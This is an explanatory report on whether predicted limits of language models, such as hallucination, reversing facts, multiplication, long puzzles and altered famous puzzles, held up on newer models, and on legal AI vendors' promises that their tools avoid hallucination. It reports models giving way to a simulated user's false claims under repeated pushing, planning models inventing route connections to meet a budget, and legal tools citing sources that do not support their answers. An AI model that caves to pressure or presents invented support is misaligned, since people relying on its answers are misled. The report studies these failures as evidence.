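Alexander claimed victory after three months, based on pictures from Google's Imagen. Readers protested, and Surge AI, a company that employs people to grade AI output, judged the dispute and disagreed with him. Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* describes what happened next.

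| Date | Image generator | Prompts passed, out of 5 | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 1 (Alexander had claimed 3) | Surge AI |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 | Surge AI |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 | Gwern, the judge named in the bet |

In the 2024 round, five people rated each picture. Surge AI also showed two borderline pictures of the astronaut to people who had not seen the prompt and asked them to describe the scene. In one, they saw a fox floating beside the astronaut, who was supposed to be holding it. In the other, they took what was meant to be lipstick for a cherry or a tongue. This is a useful check on graders, who may see what they expect once they know the prompt.

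Alexander won the bet, but his original guess of "a few months" was far too optimistic. The terms were also generous, since DALL-E 3 passed the prompt for a farmer holding a red basketball with only two good pictures out of ten. A business that printed the first picture it got would have been wrong about 80% of the time.

Marcus, in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, conceded the bet and agreed that GPT-4o was markedly better than DALL-E 2. But he objected to the claim that AI had mastered composition, because the five prompts had been public for three years. He asked GPT-4o to draw five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a three-headed bear and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels. It failed four times in a row and misjudged its own mistakes. Alexander had also found that GPT-4o could not quite combine the lipstick, the basketball, the raven, the key and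 a newspaper headline in a single picture.

Davis (2025) made a more systematic comparison in *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications*. He repeated 17 tests he had run in November 2024, giving ChatGPT three attempts at each and telling it what was wrong after each failed attempt. The number of tests it never got right fell from 11 to four. It could now draw a rabbit with four ears and a violin without a bridge. It still failed to replace an aeroplane's wings with an eagle's, and it could not draw a bicycle with no wheels but an unbroken chain. It also failed one new test, which asked for a bicycle with both pedals visible and correctly placed.

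Davis included tests that ChatGPT had passed in 2024, so unlike Alexander, he could have noticed if it had started failing them. He used ChatGPT-4o both times, which shows that a product can change a great deal under the same name. But the 17 prompts came from reports he and Marcus had written in 2022, so the model may have seen them in training, which could explain part of the gain.

### Hallucination and the scoring of forecasts

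Marcus's forecasts about reliability have held up better than his examples. He made seven predictions for 2024, including that hallucination would have no robust solution, and claimed to have got all seven right. A critic who reviewed the list at his request gave him only 3.25 out of seven, but accepted the hallucination prediction without argument.

Most of the dispute was about wording. Marcus had predicted that 2024 would bring "no massive advance", and added in brackets that there would be no GPT-5, or a disappointing one. GPT-5 did not appear that year. The critic still marked the prediction as false, considering OpenAI's new models, which reason in writing before they answer, a bigger advance than GPT-5 would have been. Marcus replied that he had explicitly named GPT-5 as the measure of a massive advance when almost everybody thought its release was imminent. He had also forecast seven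 to ten GPT-4-level models, while the critic counted more than 20. Marcus thought he deserved some credit because very few such models existed when he wrote and his number had surprised people.

At the end of 2025, Marcus reported that 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions for that year had come true. By his account, GPT-5 had not solved hallucination, and AI agents had not become reliable. He is again scoring himself, and words like "reliable" are open to interpretation. But the hallucination forecast still looks right a year later, since Gemini 4 Argon achieved its low error rate on AA-Omniscience only by not fully answering about half the questions.

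Marcus also expects that at the end of 2027 it will still be easy to find cases where AI fails to grasp composition, because of limits inherent in language models. Nobody can score this forecast yet, but its date makes it better than most. However, he did not specify how many attempts at finding such a case would still count as easy.

### Do errors compound until long answers fail?

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award and was for years Meta's chief AI scientist, has argued from arithmetic instead of examples. Language models are autoregressive, which means that they choose each token on the basis of the tokens before it. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, called such models "doomed". If each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones, an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability

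(1 − *e*)^*n*

*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) calculates that with a 1% error rate per token, a 100-token answer has a 0.99^100, or about 37%, chance of being correct. For 1,000 tokens, the chance is about one in 23,000. On his slide, LeCun added that the problem could not be fixed without a major redesign. He repeated the argument at New York University in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

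The arithmetic, which also underlies Majumdar's calculation for long answers, is right, but whether it describes real models is disputed. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, notes that it assumes every token carries the same risk of error, errors are independent of each other, and the model never recovers from one. LeCun himself called independence "a very strong assumption" in a 2024 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*).

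Dropping the assumption that errors are independent can change the result a great deal. Suppose a model writes 100 answers of 100 tokens each and gets 1% of the tokens wrong, which makes 100 wrong tokens. If these fall at random, about 37 answers contain no errors. If they all fall in the same ten answers, the other 90 contain none.

The risk of error also need not be the same for every token. *Beyond Exponential Decay* proposes that a small share of "key tokens" determines whether a long text stays coherent. If only ten of the 100 tokens could make the answer wrong, each with a 1% risk, the answer would be right about 90% of the time. The paper supports its proposal indirectly, by synthesizing other studies.

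Recovery matters most in very long work. Miranda suggests treating the model as either on or off track, with some chance of returning after it goes wrong. If it has a 1% chance of going off track at each step, and a 10% chance of returning at each step once off, the share of time it spends on track will settle at about 91% (0.10 / 0.11), however long the work lasts. It will still make errors along the way, so this helps only where a corrected error does no harm. Miranda proposes fitting both formulas to real results but does not report any.

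Tang and colleagues tested models in conversations about false claims in which a simulated user kept arguing, and their results allow a rough check of the original formula. They counted a model as having given way by a certain turn even if it later recovered. If the risk of giving way were the same at every turn and in every conversation, the share of conversations in which a model still held out at turn 25 would be its share at turn 5 raised to the fifth power. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, that predicts 97% giving way by turn 25, which matches the actual figure. It predicts 93% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 76% for GPT-5.6 Terra, but the actual figures were 74% and 65%. The formula was too pessimistic for these two models, probably because some false claims were easier to resist than others, so the conversations in which a model held out through the early turns were safer than average. All the models still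 did worse as conversations got longer.

AI models can finish some long tasks because they can recover from mistakes along the way. Planned Obsolescence (2026) reports that in May 2026 Claude Opus 4.7 finished the game Pokémon Red in about 112,000 steps. If each step had carried even a one-in-10,000 risk of an error that ended the attempt, the chance of finishing would have been about one in 73,000. Most mistakes in the game are recoverable, because a player who loses a battle can try again, but a wrong figure in a contract summary stays wrong unless somebody checks it.

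A checker can let a model recover from errors that would otherwise ruin a long task. If a 100-step task has a 1% risk of error at each step, and a checker catches nine errors in ten in time for the model to correct them, the chance of success rises from 37% to about 90%. Over 1,000 steps, the chance with the same checker falls to 37%. In mathematics, a proof checker accepts only valid steps, which allowed OpenAI to publish a computer-checked refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. LeCun's 2024 slides had said these models were not good for mathematics, reasoning, or using tools such as calculators.

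In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun replies that systems that generate many candidate answers and use a second network to pick the best are "no longer pure LLMs". By that definition, much of the recent progress does not contradict his forecast, because developers have made the redesign he called for. But many current models simply write out their reasoning, one token at a time. Buyers have no reason to care whether a product counts as a pure language model.

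Another part of LeCun's case has held up better. He said in the 2024 interview that developers could train a model on perhaps 80% of what people ask, but that the remaining questions are too many and too varied to cover. The high error rates on rare topics fit this claim. But he overstated it when he said a model would produce "complete nonsense" on anything unlike its training, since models have passed tests that researchers designed to be new to them.

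### The object on the table

LeCun's best-known example of something he thought language models would never learn is that an object on a table moves with the table when you push it. In *Yann LeCun*, an early 2022 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he argued that no text explained this, so even a future "GPT 5000" would never learn it from text.

Chatbots now answer the question correctly, but they may have learned the answer from the published transcript, which contains the explanation. The stronger objection is that a model may not need an explicit explanation. In the 2024 interview, Fridman suggested that a model could work out how gravity works from many jokes and remarks about dropped cups. LeCun answered that most of what babies learn by watching the world never appears in text, even indirectly.

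His broader claim, that models learn physics poorly from text, had some support in 2025. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), a team that included LeCun, tested whether models could tell when a video broke the laws of physics, for instance because an object vanished. Models that had learned from video by predicting an abstract description of the missing parts showed some understanding. Multimodal language models, which handle images as well as text, performed closer to chance. These results may not hold for models released since, but they show how a forecast can fail on its own example while the weakness behind it remains measurable. For a warehouse that wants software to watch its cameras, the video result is more relevant than the table example.

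### Forecasts for 2026

Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, avoided some of these problems by giving probabilities and a deadline. In January 2026 she chose two tasks in each of five areas. She thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing the easier task by the end of the year and about a 20% chance of managing the harder one. Planned Obsolescence gives her interim scores as of 13 August.

| Area | Task at 80% | In August | Task at 20% | In August |
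|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player with 50 hours' practice at Slay the Spire 2 | Not yet |
| Organising events | A child's party for about 20 | Unclear | A wedding for 100 | Far off |
| Video | A coherent four-minute film | Close | A festival-quality film of over ten minutes | Not yet |
| Designing games | A simple two-hour story game | Probably done | A ten-hour game as good as one she admires | Not yet |
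| Mathematics | The hardest problem in the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | Done | A paper fit for a top journal | Arguable |

AI improved at mathematics much faster than she forecast. Several AI systems got perfect scores at the Olympiad in July, and AI agents settled more than a dozen open research questions with computer-checked proofs. She hesitated over the journal paper only because some people doubted that the agents could explain their results well enough to write it unaided.

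AI had advanced least in organising events, though Cotra considers this roughly on track because she had expected a wedding to be difficult. She could find no public example of an AI agent that had planned even a child's party from start to finish. Every component seemed to exist, but she suspects that the set-up and computing might cost more than anyone would pay for a party. She thinks agents can't yet plan a wedding because they lack the reliability and judgement.

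Overall, she estimates that AI reached her milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted, although people she respects had told her in January that she was too optimistic about AI's progress. She scored the forecasts with a lot of help from two AI models, which gave different answers about the party. She also warns that she chose tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which makes them easier for AI than most real work.

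### Why some forecasts lasted

Whether a forecast held up depended largely on how many successes or failures it required. Alexander could win with one good picture in ten, while Marcus needs only one bad picture that he can find quickly, so both can be right about the same image generator. A buyer can't learn the failure rate on ordinary requests from either result. To measure whether a whole class of failure is becoming less common, someone has to write new questions of the same type for each model and count the errors, including on questions that earlier models got right.

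Predictions that AI would keep failing were overtaken fastest on tasks where a computer could check the answer. Automatic checks provide a reward for post-training and catch errors while the model works. Most other outputs need a person to judge them, as LeCun points out in LeCun and Manyika. A wedding seating plan, for example, can't be tested over many trials.

Forecasts also lasted longer when they identified information the model lacked. It is as safe now as it was in 2020 to predict that a chatbot without retrieval will get the rare clauses of a private handbook wrong. LeCun, by contrast, said no text explained what happens when a table is pushed, and wrongly inferred that a model couldn't answer a question about it.

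Even the successful forecasts were weakest on timing. If a company had signed a two-year contract for an image generator in June 2022 because Alexander guessed that the errors would soon go away, the contract would have ended a year before he won his bet.

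## Which limits found by testing held up on newer models?

Two of the best-known limits found by testing, on reversing facts and multiplying numbers, have shrunk a great deal, mainly because newer models write out their reasoning before they answer. Both are still easy to measure in models that answer immediately. For some other limits, such as those on long puzzles and altered versions of famous puzzles, the best evidence comes from models released by mid-2025.

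### Facts learned in one direction

GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but failed when asked who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son was. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) asked it for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it gave the right name 79% of the time. They then took the 1,573 child-parent pairs from its correct answers, gave GPT-4 the parent and asked for the child. It succeeded on only 33%, even though one right answer in ten tries counted as a success. GPT-4 had already named the parent correctly in all of these pairs, so the gap is wider than the difference between 79% and 33%.

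Nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order appears in GPT-4's training text, so the researchers also ran a controlled test. They trained GPT-3 on invented facts linking a name to a description, such as "the composer of" a certain work, with 30 facts in each order and 30 wordings of each fact. When the description came first in training, the model gave the right name from the description 96.7% of the time, but the right description from the name only 0.1% of the time. When the name came first, the model gave the right description from the name 50% of the time but never the right name from the description, and it gave the right name no higher probability than a random one. Changing the model size, adding more examples and including extra facts in both orders made no difference.

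The proposed cause is the training objective. Training on a sentence that begins with a name teaches the model to predict the description from the name, but not the name from the description. A failure of logic can't explain the result, because GPT-4 easily reverses a fact when the sentence stating it is in its input.

Newer models do much better on real facts. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They first checked whether a model had stored each fact by having it continue the original passage from just before the answer. Without reasoning, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its stored facts when the question followed the order of the passage and 74% when the question reversed it. With reasoning, the gap shrank from nine points to two. On multiple-choice questions, the reversed version was no harder for any of the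 13 models, so they could recognise answers that they could not always produce.

Many Wikipedia facts also appear elsewhere in the opposite order, so that result doesn't show that training in one direction now teaches the other. *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen, 2026) therefore repeated the experiment with invented celebrities on Gemini 2.5 Flash. After ordinary training, the model still failed to reverse the facts, even with 16 tries at each question.

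The researchers then rewarded the model for reasoning its way to correct answers, and it improved by guessing and checking. Asked in one example to name a record-breaking free-diver, it went through the people it had learned about, recalled each one's description, and rejected many, including an architect, a hoverboard racer and an astronaut. Each check went from name to description, the direction the model was trained on, so it never had to recall a name from a description. Its accuracy on a first attempt stayed low, well below its accuracy when the facts were in its input. The data set had only 120 names, and this kind of search would be much less practical for a company with 50,000 customers.

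Changes to training can help models answer reversed questions. Training on facts stated in both orders makes accuracy in the two directions nearly identical, according to *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026). *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) instead adds statements that link a name back to itself, such as "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice." On 100 invented couples, this raised a small model's accuracy on reversed questions from zero to nearly 50%. Masked diffusion models, which learn to fill in hidden words anywhere in a text, also have less trouble with reversal. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) tries to explain why.

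Even these remedies may not give a model a single fact that it can use in both directions. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) looked inside models that had learned to reverse facts by filling in hidden words. The models seemed to store each direction as a separate entry, like two phone books, one sorted by name and the other by number.

Ordinary training therefore still leaves this weakness in what a model learns, even where a product no longer shows it. This matters most to companies that pay to train a model on their own documents. If the training text says only that "Priya Shah approves adoption leave", a benefits chatbot may correctly say what Priya Shah approves but fail when an employee asks who approves adoption leave. Retrieval avoids the problem because it puts the sentence in the model's input.

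### Multiplying long numbers

In early 2023, GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly only 59% of the time, and its accuracy fell to almost zero on longer numbers. In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) also trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications. It became nearly perfect on problems of the sizes it was trained on but failed on larger ones. The same thing happened when they trained it on worked solutions, and when they trained it for much longer, at a cost of $50,000.

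Dziri and colleagues proposed two causes. The models matched parts of a problem to calculations in their training data instead of learning the general method, and small errors early in a calculation spoiled everything after it. The first cause helps explain why wrong answers often began and ended with the correct digits. The last digit of 47 × 36, for example, depends only on 7 × 6. The researchers also said that because these models produce text one piece at a time, telling them to work step by step could not solve the problem.

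That last claim no longer holds for later models. In *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025) gave eight models 500 multiplications each. The numbers were of very different sizes, and the answers had up to 15 significant digits. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Reasoning | Exactly right | Average tokens per problem |
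|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Maximal | 97.8% | 8,749 |
| GPT-5 | Minimal | 14.2% | 21 |
| GPT OSS 120B | Maximal | 87.2% | 1,820 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Maximal | 42.2% | 11,901 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Minimal | 20.6% | 101 |

The researchers told the models not to use a calculator, but they could not rule out hidden tools in the commercial products. Even if GPT-5 used no tools, its multiplication was expensive, since 8,749 tokens would cost about 17 cents at Claude Opus 5.5's output price. Reasoning also didn't guarantee a correct answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote more than GPT-5 and got fewer than half of the answers right.

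More recent results are mixed. In June 2026, *LLM Mental Math* (2025), an informal web page, added newer models to its test of seven multiplications, each repeated five times. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 each got all 35 answers right, including 987,654,321 × 123,456,789. No model had solved that problem in May 2025, but the page's answer key was slightly wrong at the time, so some correct answers may have been marked wrong. The product may well also appear in training text, so the newer models may have memorized it.

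*Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak, 2026) describes a larger test on models from Google, OpenAI, xAI and the Qwen family. Each problem's difficulty score was its total number of digits multiplied by its number of nonzero digits. For example, 47 × 36 scores 16, and two five-digit numbers without zeros score 100. Accuracy was often close to zero on problems scoring above 100. Presenting the numbers as pictures or speech usually made the results worse, although the models recognized the numbers correctly more than 99% of the time. These results probably differ from the perfect scores because the tests used different models and different amounts of reasoning, so a buyer can't assume that a recent model multiplies reliably at every reasoning setting.

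A very small transformer can learn to multiply four-digit numbers, so the architecture did not cause the failures on this task. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer transformer on problems and answers alone, and it got less than 1% right. Making it six times as deep did not help. They then trained the same two-layer design on worked solutions, removing a few steps in each round of training until only the question and answer remained. This network got 100% right without writing out any steps.

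The first network had got stuck on the middle digits of the answer. Each of these depends on many pairs of digits plus any carry from the right, and the network never learned to combine them through ordinary training. Adding a training target, the running total at each position, also fixed the problem. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) disputes part of this explanation. It points out that every step of school multiplication needs only two digits and a carry, and attributes the failure to how models lay out the calculation. Under either explanation, a developer could change what causes the failure.

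Developers could also change how models represent numbers. Kreitner and colleagues gave each number a single token built from its binary form, and small models then learned basic arithmetic almost perfectly. For most buyers, a calculator tool is simpler and cheaper, as long as the model uses it. Rough checks by eye are a poor substitute. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) found in *Close enough?* that when small Qwen models got the last few digits of a product wrong, the answer was usually still odd or even as it should be. A reader who checked only for that would miss most of those errors.

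### The Tower of Hanoi and other long tasks

The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of discs of different sizes. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disc at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. To move *n* discs, the player moves the top *n* − 1 out of the way, moves the largest, and moves the others back on top of it. Each extra disc therefore doubles the minimum number of moves and adds one, so *n* discs take at least 2^*n* − 1 moves. Three discs take at least seven moves, eight take 255 and ten take 1,023.

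In June 2025, researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which used this puzzle and three others to test models that reason before they answer. Accuracy fell to zero once the puzzles passed a certain level of complexity. The researchers took this as evidence of a basic limit on such models' reasoning.

Critics soon found problems with the experiment. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (Malek, Ge and colleagues, 2025), a study mainly from Google DeepMind, summarises two of them. Some puzzles had no solution, and the experiment may have ignored limits on how much text a model can produce. One of the critical replies began as a joke, but Malek and colleagues consider some of its points legitimate.

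The objection about length is easy to check with arithmetic. Suppose that writing down one move takes ten tokens and the model can write 64,000. It has room for the 4,095 moves that 12 discs require, but not for the 8,191 that 13 require. A model that stopped at 13 discs might still be able to work out the correct moves.

Apple's researchers had evidence that length was not the whole explanation. As the puzzles approached the difficulty at which the models' accuracy collapsed, the models began to write less reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving the models the method for solving the Tower of Hanoi did not help.

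A third possibility is that small errors compound, which is the effect LeCun based his forecast on. If a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time and never corrects a mistake, it will solve about 77% of puzzles with eight discs, 36% with ten and 2% with 12. On a chart of success rate by number of discs, this would look like a sudden collapse, even though the model was equally accurate on every move.

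Malek and colleagues found a similar decline on tasks that avoid the disputed puzzles. In one, a model had to choose which of four sets of true and false values made a logical formula true. OpenAI's o1 was right every time on short formulas, 73% of the time on longer ones and 35% on the longest, compared with 25% for guessing. In another, models planned a trip that met a budget and visited a given number of cities, and one good plan in five attempts counted as a success. When the map grew from ten cities to 20 and the number to visit rose from five to eight, DeepSeek R1's success rate fell from 90% to 5%, while o1's fell only from 100% to 75%. Models that failed often tried a few routes and declared the trip impossible, or invented connections that met the budget.

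These tests used only about 20 problems at each level, and they don't show the limits of current models. By 2025, models were failing on longer tasks than before, and the length at which they fail may have changed again since. A few lines of code can print every move for the Tower of Hanoi, so a model that can write and run a program doesn't need to list the moves from memory. Trip planning is harder to hand over to a program, because the model first has to turn the traveller's wishes into something the program can search.

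### Famous puzzles with the difficulty removed

Malek and colleagues also took 97 well-known puzzles and changed a few words in each to make the answer obvious. In one original, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. Could they all end up the same colour? They can't, but proving it takes some thought. The altered version has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, so each purple one can meet a yellow one and all of them turn maroon.

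Every model did worse on the easy versions.

| Model | Original puzzles right | Easier versions right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75% | 20% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77% | 48% |
| o1 | 87% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 63% |
| o3 | 88% | 74% |

The researchers think the models had memorised the famous puzzles and their solutions. In 22 of the 97 cases, o1 gave a wrong answer that followed the original solution almost exactly. To test this explanation, the researchers retold 64 of the easy versions in a new setting, for example by turning the chameleons into football fans who change teams. Every model did better on the retold versions. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 55% to 66% and o3's from 75% to 80%, so the models could often handle the logic when the wording no longer resembled a famous puzzle.

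Contamination usually raises scores, but here the familiar wording lowered them. Newer models and reasoning models did clearly better than older ones, which suggests that training can reduce the problem. On the 64 puzzles, o3 did slightly better on the easy versions (75%) than on the originals (73%). Its successors may have improved further, but the 2025 scores can't show that.

The same weakness could affect office work. If a contract follows a standard form except for one unusual word, a model that has read thousands of contracts with the standard wording may answer as if this one had that wording too.

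### When larger models did worse

Larger models do worse than smaller ones on some tasks, though buyers often assume otherwise. The Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest in 2022 and 2023, collected such tasks and identified 11, according to *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (Hakim, 2026). Many of them exploited memorised text, distracting information or misleading patterns. For example, a larger model that has memorised more sayings may be more likely to finish one in the usual way when the user has asked for a different ending.

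Most of these trends did not continue. When Jason Wei and colleagues at Google tried the 11 tasks on models with up to 540 billion weights, performance kept falling with size on only four. On six, it fell at first and then recovered in the largest models, and on the last it rose. Extending the trend from small and medium models would have given the wrong forecast for more than half of the tasks. These models are now several years old, so the results are weak evidence of how current ones would do.

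Hakim looked for the same effect in ordinary benchmarks, using 31 openly available models with 0.5 billion to 405 billion weights. On 115 of 1,485 questions, or 7.7%, the small models outscored the large ones by an average of 28 percentage points. Hakim attributes this to the large models writing too much and introducing errors as they did so. Raters who prefer longer answers may have taught them to write more, though the study didn't test that.

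Hakim then gave those 115 questions to three small and four large models, with and without an instruction to be brief, which for mathematics problems meant using fewer than 50 words. With the instruction, the large models' accuracy rose from 40% to 67%, while the small models' fell from 84% to 81%. The large models overtook the small ones on the questions from two of the five benchmarks, one in mathematics and one in science. On a reading test, the instruction widened the gap slightly, probably because the model needed more words to connect different parts of the passage.

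The size of the improvement is less certain than these figures suggest. Hakim had picked questions that large models tended to get wrong, so almost any change to the instructions might have corrected some of the answers. The small models' scores barely changed, however, which suggests that brevity had some real effect. Hakim also chose large models especially prone to the problem and describes the result as an upper bound. Two of the four had fewer than 70 billion weights, the minimum the study uses elsewhere to define a large model.

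A system prompt that asks for short answers takes almost no effort to try, and it may save money on output. But the models in this study answered without a separate reasoning stage, and the same instruction could make answers worse on tasks where a model needs to work through the steps, as GPT-5 did for multiplication.

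## How have vendors' promises of fixes turned out?

Developers who set a date for the end of hallucination have so far missed it. In 2024, researchers tested the best-known legal research tools that vendors had sold as avoiding hallucinations, and the tools still hallucinated on at least one question in six. Vendors have done better with narrower promises. LexisNexis promised hallucination-free linked citations, and its tool's links did lead to real documents, though the tool sometimes misdescribed their contents.

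### Forecasts with a date

Mustafa Suleyman, then chief executive of the AI company Inflection, predicted in June 2023 that hallucinations would be largely eliminated by 2025. He was wrong, even if he meant the end of 2025. Gemini 3 Pro still gave wrong answers to about 39% of the questions on the AA-Omniscience test in late 2025, though ordinary users, who can turn on search, probably saw fewer errors. Gemini 4 Argon now comes closer to his forecast, but only because it gives no full answer to about half the questions.

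Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was vaguer. He told an audience in Delhi the same month that the problem would be in "a much, much better place" in a year and a half or two years, and that people would no longer talk about it by then, according to O'Brien's *Tech experts are starting to doubt that ChatGPT and A.I. 'hallucinations'* (2023). The first prediction can't be checked because he gave no measure of improvement. The second was wrong. Two years later, in June 2025, a newsletter led with Axios' *Why AI is still making things up* (2025), and later that year OpenAI published its own paper on why models hallucinate.

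In April 2024 Raza Habib, who ran the AI start-up Humanloop, said that models are well calibrated until developers train them on human preferences. He argued that developers therefore only had to preserve this calibration, which he expected them to do within a year, as Royle (2024) reported in *AI hallucinations will be solvable within a year, ex-Google AI researcher says*. OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 support his diagnosis, and Damani and colleagues later showed that training with a different reward can greatly improve calibration. But developers had not fixed the problem in all their products by his deadline. OpenAI's o4-mini, released just as his year ran out, still guessed at nearly every SimpleQA question it could not answer.

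The linguist Emily Bender took the opposite view in O'Brien's article, calling the problem unfixable. That is too sweeping, since a model can avoid false statements by declining to answer. She also predicted that as models improved, their remaining errors would be in more obscure matters, where readers are less likely to notice them. That prediction has held up better, and there have since been many examples in legal research.

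### What the legal vendors promised

In 2023 a New York judge sanctioned two lawyers for filing a brief that cited court cases ChatGPT had made up (Hicks, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, 2026). Vendors of legal databases offered retrieval as the fix. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) collects their claims. Casetext said its assistant, CoCounsel, "does not make up facts", because it answered from reliable sources or not at all. Thomson Reuters, which bought Casetext and owns the Westlaw database, said it avoided hallucinations by relying on Westlaw's content. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations".

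The vendors used "hallucination" to mean different things. One Thomson Reuters executive seemed to mean only invented cases and laws, while another meant any plausible answer that was completely false. LexisNexis claimed only that the documents it linked to existed.

### The Stanford study

Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested three of these tools, mostly from Stanford University. They wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly before testing, so that nobody could accuse them of keeping only the questions that the tools got wrong. The set had four parts:

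- 80 were general legal questions, including some from exams for new lawyers.
- 70 had answers that depended on the place or the date, for instance because a court had overturned an earlier ruling.
- 30 asked for simple facts, such as which judge wrote an opinion.
- 22 contained a false premise. One asked for a case showing that a pedestrian could be guilty of theft for absorbing sunlight that would otherwise reach a solar panel.

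People with legal expertise graded every answer by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained anything false or cited a source that did not support it. For example, a true statement about same-sex marriage counted as a hallucination if the tool cited a case about police questioning to support it. Refusals, irrelevant answers and correct answers without citations counted as incomplete. A fourth person separately graded a sample of 48 answers and agreed with the original grades 85% of the time.

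| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 19% | 62% | At least 17% | About half |

GPT-4 hallucinated on 43% of the same questions, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026). So the vendors were right that their tools made fewer errors than a general chatbot. But the comparison favoured the vendors' tools, because GPT-4 had no documents to search and the researchers had told it not to hedge unless absolutely necessary.

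The tools also failed for different reasons. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations and 20% of Westlaw's, so a better search engine would have helped Lexis+ AI more. Westlaw's search often found useful documents that the model then misread, and reasoning errors contributed to 61% of its hallucinations. Westlaw's answers were also the longest, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, which gave them more chances to include something false.

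Many of the errors would have been hard to spot. When the researchers asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed, Lexis+ AI linked to a real case that another judge had decided. In another answer, it treated an overturned ruling as still valid and cited the case that had overturned it as support. One Westlaw answer included the claim that Nebraska's highest court had reversed the US Supreme Court on a question of federal law, which no state court can do.

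A product decision may have made Westlaw's errors harder to catch. The researchers noticed that its software sometimes repeated a rule from an overturned case without citing the case. They suspect that the software added citations after writing the answer and left out any case that Westlaw's database flagged as no longer valid. If so, readers had no citation for the claims that most needed checking.

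### The vendors' objections

The first version of the study, in May 2024, did not include the main Westlaw tool. Thomson Reuters complained that the researchers had used Ask Practical Law AI for a job it was not designed for. Stanford replied that the company had refused several requests for access to the right tool, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024). Thomson Reuters then provided access, and the Westlaw tool hallucinated at nearly twice the rate of Lexis+ AI, according to LawNext's *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates* (2024).

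Thomson Reuters next objected to the questions. Its head of Westlaw product management wrote that some were of types its customers rarely or never asked, and that the tool was about 90% accurate in the company's own tests. The first point is fair, because Magesh and colleagues chose difficult questions to test whether retrieval had solved hallucination, and they say their figures do not estimate the error rate in everyday use. But at 90% accuracy, about one answer in ten is still inaccurate. In February 2024, another Thomson Reuters executive had said that retrieval reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero".

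LexisNexis said its own data suggested a much lower rate and that it had released an improved version in late April 2024. The researchers had finished testing Lexis+ AI on 22 April, so their results don't cover that version or today's products. LexisNexis also narrowed its promise, saying it did not promise perfection, only that every linked citation would be free of hallucination.

### What has happened since

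The best later test covers other products. In July 2025, the evaluation company Vals AI put 200 questions, most of them supplied by law firms, to three specialist legal tools and ChatGPT. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who or what had written them. The specialist tools scored 78% to 81% for accuracy, ChatGPT scored 80%, and lawyers working without generative AI scored 71%, according to Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025). But the specialist tools scored six points higher than ChatGPT for citing valid and relevant sources.

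Those results may make the industry look better than it is, because vendors had to agree to take part and could withdraw before publication. Neither LexisNexis nor Thomson Reuters was among the four participants. Thomson Reuters has since built its own benchmark, and *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change* (Alexander, 2026) describes experienced lawyers reviewing CoCounsel's work on 50 of the benchmark's tasks. A vendor's own benchmark can help it improve a product, but it can't replace a test designed by someone else.

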